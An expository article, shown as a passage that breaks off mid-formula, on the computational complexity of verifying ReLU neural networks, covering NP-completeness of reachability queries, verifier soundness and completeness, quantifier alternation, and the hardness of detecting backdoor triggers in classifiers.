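# Neural-network predicates in linear real arithmetic: why satisfiability becomes hard and how verifiers respond

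## Linear real arithmetic, neural networks and the predicate that joins them

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that a network can do well on a large sample and still fail on inputs outside it.

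A proof needs a precise statement to prove, but for many networks nobody can write down the obvious one, such as a definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People can write down narrower requirements. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives one for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders, in which every condition compares a number with a constant: if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. (In this system the action with the lowest score is chosen.)

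Linear real arithmetic (LRA) is the logic of linear constraints over the real numbers. It has no predicate for neural networks. Adding one, "network N maps x to y", lets it express robustness, safety and the equivalence of two networks. Checking whether a conjunction of linear constraints is satisfiable takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete once the conjunction may also contain this predicate.

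### Linear real arithmetic

The variables in LRA formulas range over the real numbers. Bollig builds the formulas from terms. A *term* is a rational constant b, a product a·x of a rational constant and a variable, or a sum of terms. A *formula* is a comparison t ≤ t′ between terms, or a combination of formulas using "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "there exists" (∃). The other usual symbols are abbreviations. For example, t = t′ stands for "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", and "for all x, φ" stands for "there is no x with ¬φ". The arithmetic is linear because no term multiplies one variable by another.

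An *interpretation* assigns a real number to each variable, which makes the formula true or false. A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one interpretation makes it true. For example, x − y > 0 ∧ x ≥ 0 is satisfiable because it is true when x = 1 and y = 0, but x < 0 ∧ x > 1 is unsatisfiable because no number is both negative and greater than 1. Variables without a quantifier are called free variables, and satisfiability treats them as if "there exists" stood in front of them. A formula with no free variables is true or false regardless of the interpretation. For example, "for all x and y with x < y, some z lies strictly between them" is true, but it becomes false without the condition x < y.

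Two properties make LRA convenient for a computer. If a formula with rational constants is satisfiable, some rational interpretation satisfies it, so a solver can write its answer down exactly. LRA is also *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can settle every formula, however its quantifiers nest. Bollig proves this by turning formulas into automata that read the binary digits of real numbers. Richer arithmetics require more computation. According to Albarghouthi, the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case. LRA cannot express the exponentials in smooth activation functions.

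### ReLU networks and the network predicate

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. In Bollig's definition, each layer has a matrix A of rational weights, a vector b of rational biases and an activation function f, and it turns its input x into f(A·x + b). The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A *ReLU network* uses ReLU or the identity function in every layer, typically with the identity at the end.

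Such networks can compute familiar functions exactly. One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three hidden neurons with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) is x₂, the output equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of x₁ and x₂. A second network of the same shape has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It appears to approximate the maximum, but one cannot tell from the weights how rough the approximation is or whether it holds for all inputs. The same difficulty arises with trained networks, which are much larger.

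To put questions of this sort into logic, Bollig adds one new atomic formula to LRA:

N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ)

The predicate is true under an interpretation exactly when network N maps the values of x₁, …, xₘ to the values of y₁, …, yₙ. Bollig calls the extended language *neural network logic*. A formula may use the predicate several times, with the same or different networks, and combine it freely with linear inequalities.

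For ReLU networks the predicate is a shorthand, because LRA can already spell it out. Each weighted sum becomes an equation. Each ReLU with input z and output a becomes

(z ≤ 0 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ a = z)

and existentially quantified variables carry the values from one layer to the next. The resulting formula is about as long as the network is large, and it has the same solutions as the predicate, so the extended logic is decidable too. Every ReLU does bring an "or" with it, though, and a conjunction of linear inequalities has none.

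### Two specifications and their negations

*Local robustness* is the property that researchers have studied most. Take a classifier N that gives each of n classes a score and picks the class with the highest. Fix an input c that N assigns to class k, and a tolerance ε. The network is robust at c if no input within ε of c changes the class:

for all x, y: ( N(x) = y ∧ |x₁ − c₁| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |xₘ − cₘ| ≤ ε ) ⇒ ( yₖ > yⱼ for every j ≠ k )

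The absolute values keep the constraints linear, since |x₁ − c₁| ≤ ε abbreviates two linear inequalities. Distance here is the largest change in any single coordinate. The sum of the changes, or Manhattan distance, can also be written linearly with a few extra variables. Liu and colleagues give this linearity as the reason both measures are common. Euclidean distance would need squares, which are not linear.

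Definitions differ in small ways that can change the answer. Liu and colleagues require the correct class to score strictly higher than every other class, as above, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, also accept a tie for the highest score. Bollig's version is more demanding because it covers every starting point in a set R instead of one fixed c. The formula must therefore use the predicate twice, once for the original input and once for the perturbed one.

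*Equivalence* compares two networks, typically a large one and a smaller, faster one that might replace it:

for all x, y, y′: ( N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ R(x) ) ⇒ argmax(y) = argmax(y′)

R(x) is an LRA formula that describes the inputs of interest, and argmax(y) is the set of positions where y has its largest entry. LRA can express the conclusion by requiring, for every class i, that yᵢ is the maximum of y exactly when y′ᵢ is the maximum of y′. Albarghouthi points out that without R the networks would have to agree on every combination of pixels, most of which are irrelevant noise. They are very unlikely to do so, and disagreement on noise would be weak evidence that the replacement is unsafe. R is more useful when it covers a small neighbourhood around each image in a finite collection.

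Both specifications begin with "for all", and solvers look for things that exist. The bridge is a basic fact of logic: a statement holds under every interpretation exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Negating the robustness formula gives

N(x) = y ∧ |x₁ − c₁| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |xₘ − cₘ| ≤ ε ∧ ( yⱼ ≥ yₖ for some j ≠ k )

with x and y now free, hence implicitly under "there exists". A formula of this kind, which describes the counterexamples to a property, is a *query*. Any solution contains an input near c on which class k fails to win, and if no solution exists the network is robust at c. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on solving such problems, poses verification in just this form: find values for the input and output nodes that satisfy the linear constraints and agree with the network, or conclude that there are none.

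The remaining "for some j" is a disjunction over the n − 1 rival classes, which is easy to remove by checking a separate formula for each rival. Each formula is a conjunction of one network predicate, linear inequalities on the inputs and linear inequalities on the outputs. Bollig calls these *reachability formulas*. The negated equivalence formula is similar but contains two network predicates that share the input x.

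Some properties can't be handled this way. "Every output is reachable" is written "for all y there exists x with N(x) = y", and its negation still mixes the two kinds of quantifier, so no single input can be a counterexample. Robustness, equivalence and the aircraft requirement don't have this problem, and they are typical of what people verify in practice.

Practical tools exchange queries in a standard file format, VNN-LIB, which entrants in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, also read. A VNN-LIB file contains quantifier-free assertions about inputs and outputs, and the network is stored in a separate file. Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that checking a property of two networks therefore meant merging them into one model, which was not the pair that would be deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks,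 and also several applications of the same one. An answer of "SAT" means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

In Bollig's notation the first layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) with ReLU, the second has the single row (1, 1) with the identity, and all biases are zero. Suppose the output must always stay below 2.5. The query asks for a violation:

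−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ N(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ y ≥ 2.5

A little algebra settles it. For any number t, ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2. Substituting this for both neurons, and using z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, gives

y = x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2

The two absolute values always add up to twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so

y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|)

Neither part can exceed 1 on the permitted inputs, so y is at most 2, and it equals 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. The query y ≥ 2.5 is therefore unsatisfiable and the property holds.

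Lowering the threshold to 1.5 makes the query satisfiable. At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons receive 1 and the output is 2, so y ≥ 1.5 holds. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once, however it was found. The proof that y ≥ 2.5 is unsatisfiable relied on an identity specific to these weights, and a trained network with thousands of neurons has no such identity.

### P, NP and coNP

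Complexity theory distinguishes checking an answer from finding one, and measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. For a formula, that length is the number of symbols, with all constants written in binary. A problem with a yes-or-no answer belongs to **P** if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input length. A *linear program* is a conjunction of linear inequalities, often with a linear function to minimise or maximise, and can be solved in polynomial time. A network that uses only the identity as its activation function is a single linear map, so its reachability queries are linear programs and lie in P.

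A problem belongs to **NP** if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. When the problem is to decide whether a query has a solution, a counterexample such as (1, 0) is the certificate. A problem is **NP-complete** if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them.

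The class **coNP** contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Deciding whether a property holds is in coNP, because a single counterexample shows that it does not. When the property does hold, no known kind of certificate is guaranteed to be short. Bollig shows that satisfiability of existential formulas with ReLU network predicates is NP-complete, and that deciding whether the negation of such a sentence is true is coNP-complete. Even without networks, satisfiability of existential LRA formulas is NP-complete if they may use "or" freely. The reachability formula is the more striking case, because its only "or" is implicit in the network predicate.

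Whether P equals NP remains open, but most computer scientists believe that the two differ. If so, no algorithm solves every network query in polynomial time. This limit concerns the worst case, so tools may still work well on the networks people build. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the general point in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that solvers could do fine on the problems we care about even if P ≠ NP, and that P = NP could rest on an algorithm too slow to use. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how hard the queries from real networks are.

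### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never returns "holds" for a property that the network violates. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always either proves the property or produces a genuine counterexample. An *incomplete* verifier is sound but may return "unknown" when the property holds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verifiers to a communication system, distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers in the same way.

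On the two-input network, the property y < 1.5 is false, so a sound verifier must not return "holds" for it. The property y < 2.5 is true, so a complete verifier eventually returns "holds", while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Returning "unknown" is not an error, but it gives the user neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Authors define "complete" differently, so papers need to be compared with care. Liu and colleagues call a solver complete if it never answers "unknown" and its "violated" answers are always correct, and they list termination separately. In their scheme, an incomplete solver may answer "violated" when it has only failed to find a proof, so without a counterexample that answer means no more than "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead makes the correctness of "violated" answers part of soundness,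 which there covers counterexamples as well as proofs. Albarghouthi also applies "sound" and "complete" to the formula that encodes a network, calling it sound if it captures all of the network's behaviours and complete if it adds no others.

Sources disagree most about how to classify adversarial attacks, which are heuristic searches for a counterexample. Szász and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that returns "true" for every true property. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing meets that definition, since a true property has no counterexample. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on a verifier that combines upper and lower bounds, instead classifies gradient-based attacks as incomplete verifiers. Under the definitions above, the classification depends on what the attack reports after a failed search. An attack that reports "holds" is unsound because it may have missed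 a counterexample, while one that reports "unknown" is sound but can never prove that a property holds.

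## Why one network predicate makes a polynomial problem NP-complete

Conjunctions of linear inequalities are linear programs, and a predicate for an identity-only network keeps them so. With a ReLU network, the same problem becomes NP-complete. Bollig covers both sides of this jump, for formulas whose variables are free or existentially quantified:

| What the formula may contain | Deciding satisfiability |
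|---|---|
| Linear inequalities joined by "and" | in P |
| The same, plus one predicate for an identity-only network | in P |
| The same, plus one predicate for a ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", no network | NP-complete |
| Linear inequalities and any number of ReLU network predicates, joined by "and" and "or" | NP-complete |

The bottom two rows show that the complexity class stays the same when network predicates are added to formulas that may already use "or" freely. The difficulty therefore comes from the predicate's ability to express disjunction, which a plain conjunction lacks. A translation into LRA proves that the predicate is no harder than "or", and an encoding of Boolean formulas as networks proves that it is at least as hard.

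### Translating the predicate into LRA

The translation writes an equation for each weighted sum and a two-case formula for each ReLU, with quantified variables for the values in between.

The two-input network from the previous section, with a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of its hidden neurons, becomes

there exist z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂ such that

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ∧ z₂ = x₁ − x₂

∧ ( (z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ a₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ > 0 ∧ a₁ = z₁) )

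∧ ( (z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ a₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ > 0 ∧ a₂ = z₂) )

∧ y = a₁ + a₂

The extra variables keep the formula about as long as the description of the network. Without them, one would have to substitute each neuron's whole expression into every neuron of the next layer, and the formula could grow exponentially with depth.

A formula may also contain the negated predicate N(x) ≠ y. Negating the translation directly would turn its "there exists" into "for all" and take the formula out of the existential fragment. Bollig instead introduces variables z for the network's output and requires that N(x) = z and that yᵢ ≠ zᵢ for at least one i. This works because a network has exactly one output for each input.

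The translated formula is short, but multiplying out the "or"s gives one conjunction for each activation pattern, meaning each way of declaring every ReLU active or inactive. Each conjunction is only a linear program, but k ReLUs give 2ᵏ of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

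### The upper bound: guessing an activation pattern

An activation pattern can serve as the NP certificate for a satisfiable query. It takes one bit per ReLU, and checking it means solving one linear program. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give the proof. For every ReLU with input z and output a, the pattern determines which constraints replace it:

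- active: z ≥ 0 and a = z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0

Any solution of the resulting linear program satisfies every ReLU, so it also solves the query. Conversely, any solution of the query determines a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and it solves the linear program for that pattern. A ReLU with z = 0 can be treated as either active or inactive, because both options give a = 0.

On the two-input network, the query y ≥ 1.5 has the certificate "both active". The linear program then contains x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and y = 2x₁, and the input (1, 0) solves it. For y ≥ 2.5 every pattern fails:

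| Active neurons | Output y | Largest y on the permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| second only | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Using an input such as (1, 0) as the certificate, which seems more natural, requires a bound on the input's length. The NP-completeness claim goes back to Katz and colleagues, whose proof, according to Sälzer and Lange, guesses an input, computes the output and checks the constraints. The computation takes time polynomial in the input's length, but the proof doesn't bound that length. It therefore doesn't rule out satisfiable queries whose only solutions are real numbers with exponentially many digits, which would be too long for an NP certificate.

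If a formula may multiply variables, even one of moderate length can have a solution too long to write down. For example, the constraints x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁·x₁, x₃ = x₂·x₂ and so on force xₖ to be 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹, which has more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ binary digits. Proving NP membership therefore requires showing that linear constraints and ReLUs cannot force solutions this long.

Guessing the activation pattern avoids the problem, because the pattern's length depends only on the number of ReLUs. The journal version of Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) combines the pattern with a standard fact about linear programs: if one with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Every satisfiable network query therefore has a satisfying input of polynomial length, so guessing the input also works. Katz and colleagues had the right result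 and a usable certificate, but gave no argument that the certificate is short.

Only the pattern has to be guessed. Once every ReLU's phase is known, linear programming finds the input in polynomial time, however many input dimensions there are. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, trying every pattern solves the whole problem in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange also consider proving NP membership by translating the query into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. That translation needs a bound on the value of every neuron, which in general exists only if the query bounds every input.

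### The lower bound: Boolean formulas as networks

Proofs of the other direction usually start from 3SAT, whose variables X₁, X₂, … are each true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins three literals with "or", and a 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, translating it into network queries in polynomial time shows that those queries are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

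Bollig uses this formula as an example:

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄)

The network has one input xᵢ per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A positive literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ and a negated literal ¬Xᵢ has the value 1 − xᵢ. If the three literals of a clause have the values r₁, r₂ and r₃, the network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

When all three literals are false, c = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. When at least one is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so c = 1. The ReLU is what makes a clause with two or three true literals count only once. For the example, the three clause values are

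c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

c₃ = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The output y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ counts the satisfied clauses, and the query asks for y = 3. Four inputs show how this works, and how it fails:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
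| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first three rows are correct. Setting only X₂ and X₄ to true satisfies the formula, and the next two assignments each violate one clause. The last row corresponds to no true-or-false assignment, yet the network counts every clause as satisfied. This happens for every 3SAT formula when all inputs are ½. A literal and its negation then both have the value ½, so the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, the ReLU receives −0.5, and the clause counts as satisfied. For example, the formula with all eight possible clauses over X₁, X₂ and X₃ is unsatisfiable, because every true-or-false assignment violates exactly one clause. So y = 7 on every Boolean input, but y = 8 when all inputs are ½, which would make the query satisfiable.

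Linear constraints on the inputs cannot exclude the value ½. If two points satisfy a conjunction of linear inequalities, so does the point halfway between them, and a conjunction that permits both 0 and 1 must permit ½ as well. (Bollig and Sälzer and Lange say instead that such conjunctions describe only boxes. That is true when each inequality mentions a single variable, but the midpoint argument covers all of them.)

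The network therefore needs a second gadget, which it applies to each input r:

bool(r) = ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½

One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other gives the distance from r to ½. Hence bool(r) = |r − ½| − ½, which is zero exactly when r is 0 or 1. At r = ½ it is −½. The network outputs bᵢ = bool(xᵢ) for each input along with y, and the complete query is

N(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (y, b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄) ∧ b₁ = 0 ∧ b₂ = 0 ∧ b₃ = 0 ∧ b₄ = 0 ∧ y = 3

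The input (0, 1, 0, 1) still solves the query, while the all-½ input fails because every bᵢ is −½. In general, the query's solutions are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, which is 11 for the example, so the translation takes polynomial time. Together with the upper bound, this makes the satisfiability of a single network predicate with linear constraints NP-complete. The problem remains NP-hard even under tighter restrictions on the network's shape.

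The Boolean gadget was another weak point in the early proofs. The one that Sälzer and Lange attribute to Katz and colleagues computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. It was meant to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1, but it admits every x between 0 and 1 when ε is at most ½. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs receive −0.4, so the result is 0, which is allowed. Since the all-½ input satisfies every clause, the flawed reduction would turn every 3SAT formula into a satisfiable query. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a later version of their article. Another early proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, represents truth values by the sign of a number. But numbers with the same sign can have different signs after the same value is added to them. Adding 2 to −3 gives a negative number, while adding 2 to −1 gives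 a positive one.

The equation bool(r) = 0 uses two ReLUs to express "r = 0 or r = 1" without an explicit "or", and this disjunction is enough for hardness. When every literal is 0 or 1, a clause is true exactly when the linear inequality r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≥ 1 holds, so the clauses need no ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange use this in a variant of the reduction where only the Boolean gadgets contain ReLUs. The hardness therefore comes from forcing numbers to be 0 or 1, which also separates integer programming from linear programming.

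### Proving a property instead of refuting it

Deciding whether a property holds means deciding whether its query is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete. Hardness follows from the 3SAT network, because the property "no input gives y = m with every bᵢ equal to 0" is true exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Proving that a property holds by checking patterns one by one can take 2ᵏ linear programs. Confirming y < 2.5 on the two-input network this way took all four rows of the table. A cleverer proof may be much shorter, like the one using the identity for absolute values in the previous section. But if every true property had a polynomial-length proof that an algorithm could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

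Adding more variables under the same "for all" does not raise the complexity class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives the example of non-interference, the requirement that a network's output not depend on certain secret inputs. This means that N(x) = N(x′) for all inputs x and x′ that agree on everything public. Non-interference can be checked by comparing two copies of the network that share their public inputs, so it reduces to equivalence, and like equivalence it is coNP-complete. Monotonicity, which credit scoring may need so that a higher risk factor never lowers the risk score, is also coNP-complete.

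### Alternating quantifiers and the polynomial hierarchy

The complexity class can change when a formula contains both "for all" and "there exists". For example, refuting "every output is reachable" requires naming an output y and showing that no input produces it, and the second step is a coNP question.

The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies such problems. Its first level consists of NP (Σ₁ᵖ) and coNP (Π₁ᵖ). At the second level, Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a short u such that, for all short v, a polynomial-time check succeeds?" In Π₂ᵖ the order is "for all u there is a v". Each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Each level contains the ones below it, and most complexity theorists believe no two levels are equal.

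Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that LRA matches this hierarchy level by level. For any fixed k, deciding LRA sentences with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for Σₖᵖ if the first block is "there exists" and for Πₖᵖ if it is "for all". A block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind. So although the variables range over infinitely many real numbers, each alternation adds no more complexity than it does for Boolean variables.

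The theorem also applies to formulas containing networks. The translation of N(x) = y puts "there exists" in front of the network's intermediate values, but Wurm points out that this adds no alternation, even under a "for all", because the input determines those values. If G(x, v) is the formula stating that v lists the network's values on input x, then "there exists x such that …" becomes "there exist x and v such that G(x, v) and …", while "for all x, …" becomes "for all x and v, if G(x, v) then …". In both cases v joins the same quantifier block as x, so reachability of every output is in Π₂ᵖ.

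This argument gives only an upper bound for any particular property. Sontag's theorem guarantees that some sentences with a given sequence of quantifiers are hard, but a specific question about networks may be easier than its quantifiers suggest. Hardness needs a separate reduction each time, and for several properties in Wurm's classification nobody has found one:

| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
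|---|---|---|
| Does some permitted input give a forbidden output? | ∃ input | NP-complete |
| Are two networks equivalent? | ∀ input | coNP-complete |
| Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | ∀ input, ∀ input | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger from a finite alphabet force a chosen class? | ∃ trigger, ∀ input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does some real-valued trigger force a chosen class? | ∃ trigger, ∀ input | in Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open |
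| Does every permitted input have a small perturbation that changes its class? | ∀ input, ∃ perturbation | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |

### Detecting backdoor triggers

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, typically through its training data. The network works normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, and then it chooses the attacker's class whatever the rest of the image shows. In Wurm's version of the detection problem, we are given a network, the positions of the patch, a finite set of values that each patch coordinate may take, linear constraints on the inputs and a target class. We must decide whether the patch can be filled so that the network assigns every permitted input containing it to the target class.

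This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the patch values come from a finite alphabet. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because a trigger is a short list of values that one can guess, and checking that it works on all inputs is a coNP question.

To prove hardness, Wurm reduces from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Given a 3SAT formula φ whose variables are split into two groups, u and v, the problem asks whether some assignment to u makes φ false for every assignment to v. The patch holds the u-variables, with 0 and 1 as its permitted values, and the rest of the input holds the v-variables. The network has two outputs, the number of satisfied clauses and the constant m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. It picks class 2, the target, exactly when the number of satisfied clauses is below m − ½. A patch therefore forces class 2 on every input exactly when no choice of v satisfies all m clauses.

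For example, let φ be (u ∨ v ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬v), so that m = 2 and the constant is 1.5. With the patch u = 0, the formula requires both v and ¬v, so at most one clause can hold and the network always outputs class 2, which makes 0 a trigger. With u = 1, both clauses hold, the count is 2, and the network outputs class 1, so 1 is not a trigger.

The clause gadget from the 3SAT reduction would fail here because the v-inputs are real numbers, and setting them to ½ would satisfy clauses improperly. A Boolean gadget would not help either, since the target class must win on all inputs, not only Boolean ones. Wurm instead gives the literal v the value 2(v − ½), clipped to [0, 1], and ¬v the value 2(½ − v), clipped the same way. Any real input then satisfies at most as many clauses as the Boolean input obtained by rounding it.

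At exactly ½, this encoding makes a variable and its negation both false. That is harmless for v but not for the patch. If the trigger could take any real value, setting a patch coordinate to ½ would make every literal of that variable false, which no truth assignment can do. For example, (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u) is true for both values of u, so no Boolean trigger exists, but a trigger of ½ gives a clause count of 0 and forces class 2. The reduction therefore fails for real-valued triggers, and whether that version is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard remains open. Wurm suggests this failure may explain why gradient-based scanners, which search over continuous values, sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. This is still a conjecture, because the example is an artificial formula and not a trained network.

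The completeness result limits what a detector built on an ordinary robustness verifier can do. Even if the verifier could decide every coNP problem instantly, a scanner that made polynomially many calls to it, with polynomial work in between, could not solve every instance of the finite-alphabet problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all levels above some point are equal. Trying every trigger works, but the number of triggers grows exponentially with the size of the patch. A 3 × 3 patch of black-or-white pixels has 512 fillings, which is easy to search, but with 256 grey levels it has about 5 × 10²¹.

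Wurm's definition also differs from what a security team would want to find. It requires the trigger to succeed on every permitted input, so a backdoor that works on 99% of images does not count. But it does include patches that force a class by accident.

### Where Sontag's theorem stops applying

In all of these results, the inputs vary but the weights are fixed, so the network multiplies its inputs only by constants. If the weights can vary too, for instance because hardware faults alter the stored values, a neuron computes w·x with both factors unknown, which LRA cannot express. Wurm shows that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some weights within given intervals, together with some permitted input, can produce a forbidden output. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and researchers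 generally believe it is larger.

The result holds even for networks that use only the identity function, where every query with fixed weights is a linear program. It also holds when the intervals shrink as the network grows, so tighter manufacturing tolerances do not make the problem easy. The proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections, as is routine in convolutional networks. The complexity is open for networks in which every connection has its own weight and interval.

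Sontag's theorem also requires a fixed number of quantifier alternations. Without a limit on alternations, no single level of the hierarchy is known to contain the problem. One decision procedure turns formulas into automata, and Bollig cites a proof by Klaedtke that a suitable automaton never needs to be more than doubly exponential in size. This bound is much smaller than the procedure's steps suggest, because eliminating an existential quantifier and then negating the result can enlarge the automaton exponentially, and a formula may require this many times. The doubly exponential algorithms for polynomial inequalities also cover LRA.

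Doubly exponential growth is still severe, because 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 decimal digits when n = 10. The translation of ReLU predicates is polynomial, so the complexity of full LRA stays doubly exponential when networks are added. Checking robustness or equivalence avoids this growth because it needs only one block of quantifiers.

### Which conclusions assume P ≠ NP

The completeness results are theorems and assume nothing. The reduction from 3SAT is valid whether or not P equals NP, and so is the proof that a trigger detector solves a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Assumptions enter when one concludes that something cannot be done efficiently, and different conclusions need different ones:

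| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides every ReLU network query | P ≠ NP |
| Some true properties have no short, efficiently checkable proof | NP ≠ coNP |
| Polynomially many verifier calls cannot detect every finite-alphabet trigger | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to the class of problems solvable this way |

The assumptions in the lower rows are stronger. If P = NP, then coNP and every other level of the hierarchy also equal P, and all three conclusions fail. Even if P ≠ NP, NP could still equal coNP, and then every true property would have a short proof, though it might be hard to find. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than certifying robustness, but the proof depends on the assumption in the last row.

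These conclusions concern the worst case, and the networks in the 3SAT reduction have carefully chosen weights, such as −1 and ½, that training would hardly produce. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian on whether the hardness depends on these exact values. Even with small random noise added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

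## How network shape and activation function change the difficulty

The NP-completeness result applies to ReLU networks in general, so particular shapes could still be easy to verify. Most of the obvious restrictions, such as allowing only one hidden layer, few inputs or very narrow layers, do not make verification easy. If a smooth function such as the sigmoid replaces ReLU, nobody knows whether an algorithm for exact verification even exists.

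### Few ReLUs, one hidden layer and simple weights

Limiting the number of ReLUs does make verification easier, as the previous section showed, because a verifier can then try every activation pattern. With ten ReLUs, it has to solve 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs the network has, but every ten more ReLUs multiply that number by about a thousand.

Limiting the number of layers does not help. The 3SAT network in the previous section had one output for each Boolean gadget and another for the clause count. Sälzer and Lange merge them into a single output and need only one hidden layer. Their network takes inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

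y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (v₁ + … + vₘ)

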